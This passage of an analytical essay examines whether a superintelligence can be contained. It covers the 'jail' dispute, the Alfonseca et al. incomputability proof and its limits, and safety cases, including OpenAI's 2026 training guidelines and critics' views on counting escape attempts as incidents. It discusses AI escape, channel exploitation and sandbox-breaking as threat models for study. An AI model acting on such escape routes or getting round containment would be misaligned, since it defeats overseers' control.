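2. Look for a sentence without it about which the two sides still disagree, where this disagreement was part of the original dispute.
3. If they find one, the dispute was about more than the word. If they can't, it was probably only verbal.

He allowed for an exception in the last step. Some concepts may be so basic that nobody can express a disagreement about them in other terms, and in those cases failing to find a sentence proves little. "Jail" is hardly that basic, so the test should work on it.

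Some people claim that "An AI can always be jailed", and others that "No jail can hold a superintelligence". These claims seem to contradict each other directly, since the first means that every AI has some jail that would hold it and the second means that some AIs have none. If both sides meant the same thing by their words, one example could settle the matter. *On Controllability of AI* quotes Yudkowsky making this point about claims that Friendly AI is impossible: "It only takes a single counterexample to falsify a universal quantifier."

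Decivre's hard drive, with an AI on it that nobody ever runs, seems to be a counterexample to "no jail can hold a superintelligence". It wouldn't persuade anybody who believes the claim, because they would answer that this isn't what they meant by a jail. This suggests that at least part of the dispute is about what "jail" means.

So bar "jail", along with "box", "confine", "contain", "hold", "escape" and "safe", since any of these would let the same ambiguity back in. The two sides then have to argue about sentences like these:

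| Sentence | Do they still disagree? |
| --- | --- |
| A program that nobody runs does nothing | No |
| A superintelligence that talks freely to thousands of people for years will probably find somebody to act for it | Probably not |
| Some channel is narrow enough that a superintelligence couldn't use it to do serious harm, yet wide enough to be worth having | Yes |
| People who have such a channel will keep it narrow when others offer them money or cures to widen it | Yes |
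| People will notice that an AI has become too capable for its channel before it takes advantage of this | Yes |

No definition would settle the three remaining disagreements. The first is about the width of the channel, and Vinge's argument about a fast prisoner bears on it. The second is about whether people will keep the channel narrow. Feynman's argument bears on that, and he could be right about it even if he is wrong about the width. The third is about whether people will notice in time, and research on how quickly AI systems improve bears on it.

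Two people may also still disagree about *p*. They could accept the same estimate, say a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster over ten years, but differ about whether that is low enough. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy allows only a *p* of zero. He wrote that people can hope for "Safer AI" but never for AI that is 100 per cent safe, and that where an AI could threaten human existence "there is no such thing as partial safety". An engineer who accepts a *p* of one in a million might agree with him about every fact and still call the same AI safe.

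Yampolskiy also chose the hardest class, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, reasoning that people who could control that could control anything simpler. This is sound, but a jail that fails against the hardest case may still be good enough for an easier one. He considered a fixed program that plays noughts and crosses to be fully controllable, because people can verify its source code.

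"Impossible", like "jail", needs care because it has more than one meaning. *On Controllability of AI* quotes Yudkowsky distinguishing a mathematical proof of impossibility, derived from specified axioms, from the ordinary sense of "I can't see any way to do that". He said he had always meant the ordinary sense. Vinge's "intrinsically impractical" also fits that sense, since he gave a thought experiment rather than a proof.

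### The proof that containment is incomputable

The one well-known attempt at a mathematical proof is *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), which argues that containment is impossible "due to fundamental limits inherent to computing itself". A journal published a later version in 2021, and people often cite the result as if it settled whether a jail could work.

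"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" defines a superintelligent machine as one whose program *R* receives the state of the world as its input *D*, acts on the world according to its output, and can simulate any other program. The machine is "containable" if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that *R* will harm people, and lets it act otherwise. This strategy needs a function Harm(*R*, *D*) that decides whether running *R* on *D* would harm people, and a function Control(*R*, *D*) that blocks the program if it would and runs it if it would not.

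The proof relies on Turing's result that no method can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. This is known as the halting problem. To see why, suppose such a method exists, and call it Halt. We could then write a program called Contrary, which takes the code of any program and uses Halt to find out whether that program stops when given its own code as input. Contrary runs for ever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. If we give Contrary its own code, it stops if and only if it doesn't stop. This is a contradiction, so Halt can't exist.

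Alfonseca and colleagues then argued as follows:

1. Suppose that Harm exists, always finishes, and gives the right answer for every program and input.
2. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. Running *T* on *I* harms nobody, because it is an isolated calculation.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs *T* on *I* and then runs HarmHumans, a routine that harms people and takes a finite time.
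4. HaltHarm reaches the harmful routine only if *T* stops. So HaltHarm harms people if *T* stops, and harms nobody if *T* runs for ever.
5. Use Harm to check HaltHarm. If it answers yes, *T* stops. If it answers no, *T* never stops.
6. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem for every program, which Turing showed to be impossible. So Harm can't exist.
7. Control relies on Harm. A superintelligence can run any program, including ones like HaltHarm, so no method can contain it in the sense defined.

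Suppose a program checks each even number above two in turn and releases a poison if it finds one that is not the sum of two prime numbers. Mathematicians believe, but have not proved, that no such number exists, so nobody knows whether the program is dangerous. Knowing more about poison wouldn't help, because finding out would mean solving this famous problem about prime numbers.

#### What the proof leaves undefined

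The proof does not depend on what harm is. HarmHumans is only the name of a routine. If that routine rang a bell instead, the same steps would show that no method can decide, for every program, whether it will ring a bell.

The result therefore holds for any definition of harm, as long as a program can cause that harm in a finite time. But the proof doesn't help keepers choose an event *E*. They would still have to decide whether a drug that damages the kidneys of one patient in 100 has harmed people in the relevant sense, and whether this outweighs the cure. Alfonseca and colleagues assumed, "for the sake of exposition", that somebody had already written down a perfectly reliable set of control strategies in a precise programming language, but writing those down is most of the difficulty that keepers have.

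#### What it does not show

The proof shows that no method can judge every program. Keepers have one particular AI, and the proof doesn't rule out judging that one. For example, we can judge the program that plays noughts and crosses.

A better example is the "busy beaver", which Alfonseca and colleagues used to show how hard such problems are. Among very simple computers with a fixed number of internal states, the busy beaver is the one that writes the most symbols on a blank tape before it stops. No general method can identify busy beavers. In 2016, the record for machines with five states was 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, and researchers had not yet determined whether about 40 other machines could do better. In 2024, the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, solved this particular case of a problem that has no general solution by proving that the record holder was the five-state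 busy beaver.

This example also partly supports the pessimists. The record for five states was set in 1989 and took 35 years to confirm, even though the machines were far simpler than any modern AI. With six states, the best machine known in 2016 wrote more than 10^18267 symbols. The keepers' particular AI may be impossible to judge in practice, but the proof doesn't show that it is.

The paper's definition of containment is also stricter than safety requires. A strategy has to block every harmful program and allow every harmless one. Keepers could drop the second requirement and run only programs they have proved harmless. If they examined 1,000 programs and could prove only 40 harmless, they would block the other 960, including many that would have done no damage. They would lose a lot of useful work, but they wouldn't need to solve the halting problem.

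The proof that superintelligence can't be contained also has little bearing on whether isolation works, because its second step assumes that *T* can run without harming anybody while it is isolated from the outside world. An AI in Dan's machine with no means of communication would be isolated in the same way. It wouldn't count as contained in the paper's sense, because the isolation also blocks it when it would do good, but most people who ask whether a jail can hold a superintelligence aren't asking for a jail that lets it do good.

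Setting a time limit also changes the result. No method can decide for every program whether it will ever do harm, but someone could in principle find out whether a program will do harm within its first million steps by running it for that many steps in isolation. This requires simulating everything the program would act on, including the people who read its answers, so it would be hopeless in practice for a superintelligence. The obstacle in that case is the difficulty of building the simulation, not the halting problem.

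Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They noted that engineers can prove useful properties of restricted kinds of program, for example in train scheduling, but thought this couldn't help with superintelligence, because a machine that helps with epidemics, poverty and climate change has to have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as its input. They may be right about that machine, which has wide input and output channels. An oracle that gives yes-or-no answers to a few fixed questions has much narrower ones, and whether it could be useful enough is one of the disagreements that remained after Chalmers's test.

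They also drew a broader conclusion from Rice's theorem than the mathematics allows. Under the theorem, any non-trivial property of what a program computes is undecidable, but they stated it for any non-trivial property of a machine and applied it to whether a machine is intelligent. Some properties of machines are decidable. For example, people can tell whether a machine has exactly five internal states by counting them. As Fox objected, the theorem doesn't automatically cover the traits of machines.

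An ordinary laptop can also run any program that fits in its memory, so by the same argument nobody can contain a laptop. Alfonseca and colleagues accepted something close to this, noting that people already run billions of programs on connected machines "without any formal guarantee of their absolute safety". The result is a good reason to distrust anyone who offers a perfect test for harmful programs, but it doesn't show how likely a particular AI is to escape from a particular box.

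### Do engineers need definitions?

An engineer might object that people build good locks, firewalls and bridges without first agreeing on what "safe" means. The engineer could cite Babcock and colleagues, who treated boxing, containment and confinement as the same thing and went on to design a container, which seems more useful than arguing over vocabulary.

But their guidelines also include a threat model, which is an account of what an attacker might want and be able to do. They wanted researchers to estimate upper and lower bounds on how well an AGI at different levels of intelligence could find particular kinds of security flaw. Such bounds are a way to fix the class *A*. The guidelines also set criteria for success. Independent experts should eventually become confident in the design, perhaps after a few simple repairs. The design should cover all the reasonable ways in which AGI might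 arise, and researchers should be able to use it without breaking something essential to get round an inconvenient limit.

That last criterion shows why it matters where the container's boundary lies. If a researcher disables part of the container to get her work done and the AGI then gets out, the software may have worked as its designers intended. Whether the container failed depends on whether it includes the researcher. Babcock and colleagues evidently thought it did, since they counted such a design as their own failure.

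The safe industry does something similar. The testing company UL gives a burglary rating called TL-30 to a safe if testers with a specified set of tools can't get through its door in 30 minutes of working time. Another version of the rating covers all six sides. A bank can use these ratings without a theory of security, because each one specifies the attacker, the target, the time allowed, and what counts as getting in. The ratings don't cover a burglar with better tools or a manager who gives away the combination.

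So the objection is right about words, because a team doesn't have to persuade others to use "containment" in its sense, as long as it fills in the letters for its own container. The problem arises when someone uses one team's result to answer another team's question, as when people cite Yudkowsky's games against a gatekeeper as evidence about software.

A stronger version of the objection is that engineers often discover what they left out of a specification when something breaks, and nobody needs a definition to recognise a collapsed bridge. This works when people can see the failure and survive it, but the failure of an AI jail may be neither visible nor survivable. Babcock and colleagues warned that many of the predicted scenarios "do not allow second chances". A false answer that changes the world in line with the AI's goals might also leave no visible sign, so a team would look for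 evidence of it only if it had already decided to count it as a failure.

### Safety cases

A safety case, the kind of structured argument that OpenAI hopes to produce, is a natural place to state such a claim in full. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy "in a given context". This definition can include most of the letters, because the context can specify the boundary, the channels and the time, and "acceptably" calls for an event and a limit on its probability.

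Calling something a safety case doesn't specify what counts as safe enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" interchangeably with "does not pose unacceptable risk". That is fair, but a developer still has to say which risks are unacceptable.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* applied the idea to models still in training. It proposes that developers should have to complete structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

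The guidelines' statements about containment are mostly instructions. As The Indian Express quotes them, developers should keep testing the sandbox, its hosting infrastructure and the outer perimeter "to find and close any gaps". This is good advice, but it isn't a claim that could be true or false. A developer could follow it for a year, close every gap it found, and still have a sandbox that the next model gets out of. The safety case for a particular run would have to make a claim about containment and use this work to support it.

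The guidelines do settle some of its terms:

| Term | What the guidelines settle | What the safety case for a run would still have to state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *A*, the class of system | Models in frontier reinforcement learning runs | How capable the model could become during the run |
| *B*, the boundary | Three layers: the sandbox, the infrastructure around it and the perimeter | Which layer the model has to cross before containment has failed |
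| *C*, the channels | Every service that the model could touch during training | Which services those are |
| *T*, the time | The training run, with a pause if a new problem may invalidate the case | How long the evidence stays good as the model changes |
| *E*, the event | Misalignment incidents, which become more serious by degrees | Whether an attempt that fails is an incident |
| *p*, the limit on risk | Who decides whether the risk is acceptable | How much risk they should accept |

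OpenAI's guidelines are clearest about the stage of development, since they cover only reinforcement learning. They are also clearer than most claims about AI jails on how long a safety case holds. According to 卜's Chinese news report on the guidelines, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, developers should have a plan to pause all affected runs at once if they discover something that may invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw. The safety case therefore stops applying when its evidence is no longer valid, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

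卜 describes a procedure instead of giving a number for *p*. Someone from another team looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissent that includes an independent view of the risk. The training team has to answer the dissent. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. This procedure makes it clear who decides and makes it harder for a team to approve its own work. But two leaders could read the same case, agree on a one-in-50 chance of an incident, and vote differently.

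Critics soon disagreed with OpenAI about both the event and the limit. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the guidelines but wanted to count an incident as soon as a model intends or attempts something, even if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up for strategic reasons. If a model tried to leave its sandbox 40 times during a run and the sandbox stopped it every time, the run would have 40 incidents under this definition and none if only successful escapes counted. The count of 40 is much more informative about the model, although zero is the right figure for judging the sandbox.

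Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes, objected to what he saw as OpenAI's default position, that the training has to happen and the company will try to minimise incidents. He thought a company should train this way only if it can guarantee that it won't interfere with public infrastructure or other businesses, which sets *p* at zero. A promise to minimise incidents sets no limit, because a company that cuts them from 100 to 50 may have done its best. Thezvi took a position between these two and would accept some interference if the damage stayed well within what OpenAI could pay and OpenAI paid it, but not if the damage might be unbounded. Heelan, OpenAI and thezvi could agree about how well the sandbox works and still disagree about whether to start the run.

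OpenAI's later statements are more specific about the event to be prevented. The Greek news site InfoCom reported in October 2026 that the company now treats it as a necessary condition that it can prevent a model's unauthorised access to the open Internet at any time. This specifies what must be prevented and for how long, but whether access is "unauthorised" again depends on what the keepers permitted. In November, OpenAI described tests in which its strongest models try to reach the live Internet, escape security boundaries, or communicate with agents from which they are meant to be isolated. An outsider could check whether any of these had happened in a given test. But to move a model to the next stage, the company requires its combined protections to be "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access", which leaves the reviewers to decide how much risk is acceptable.
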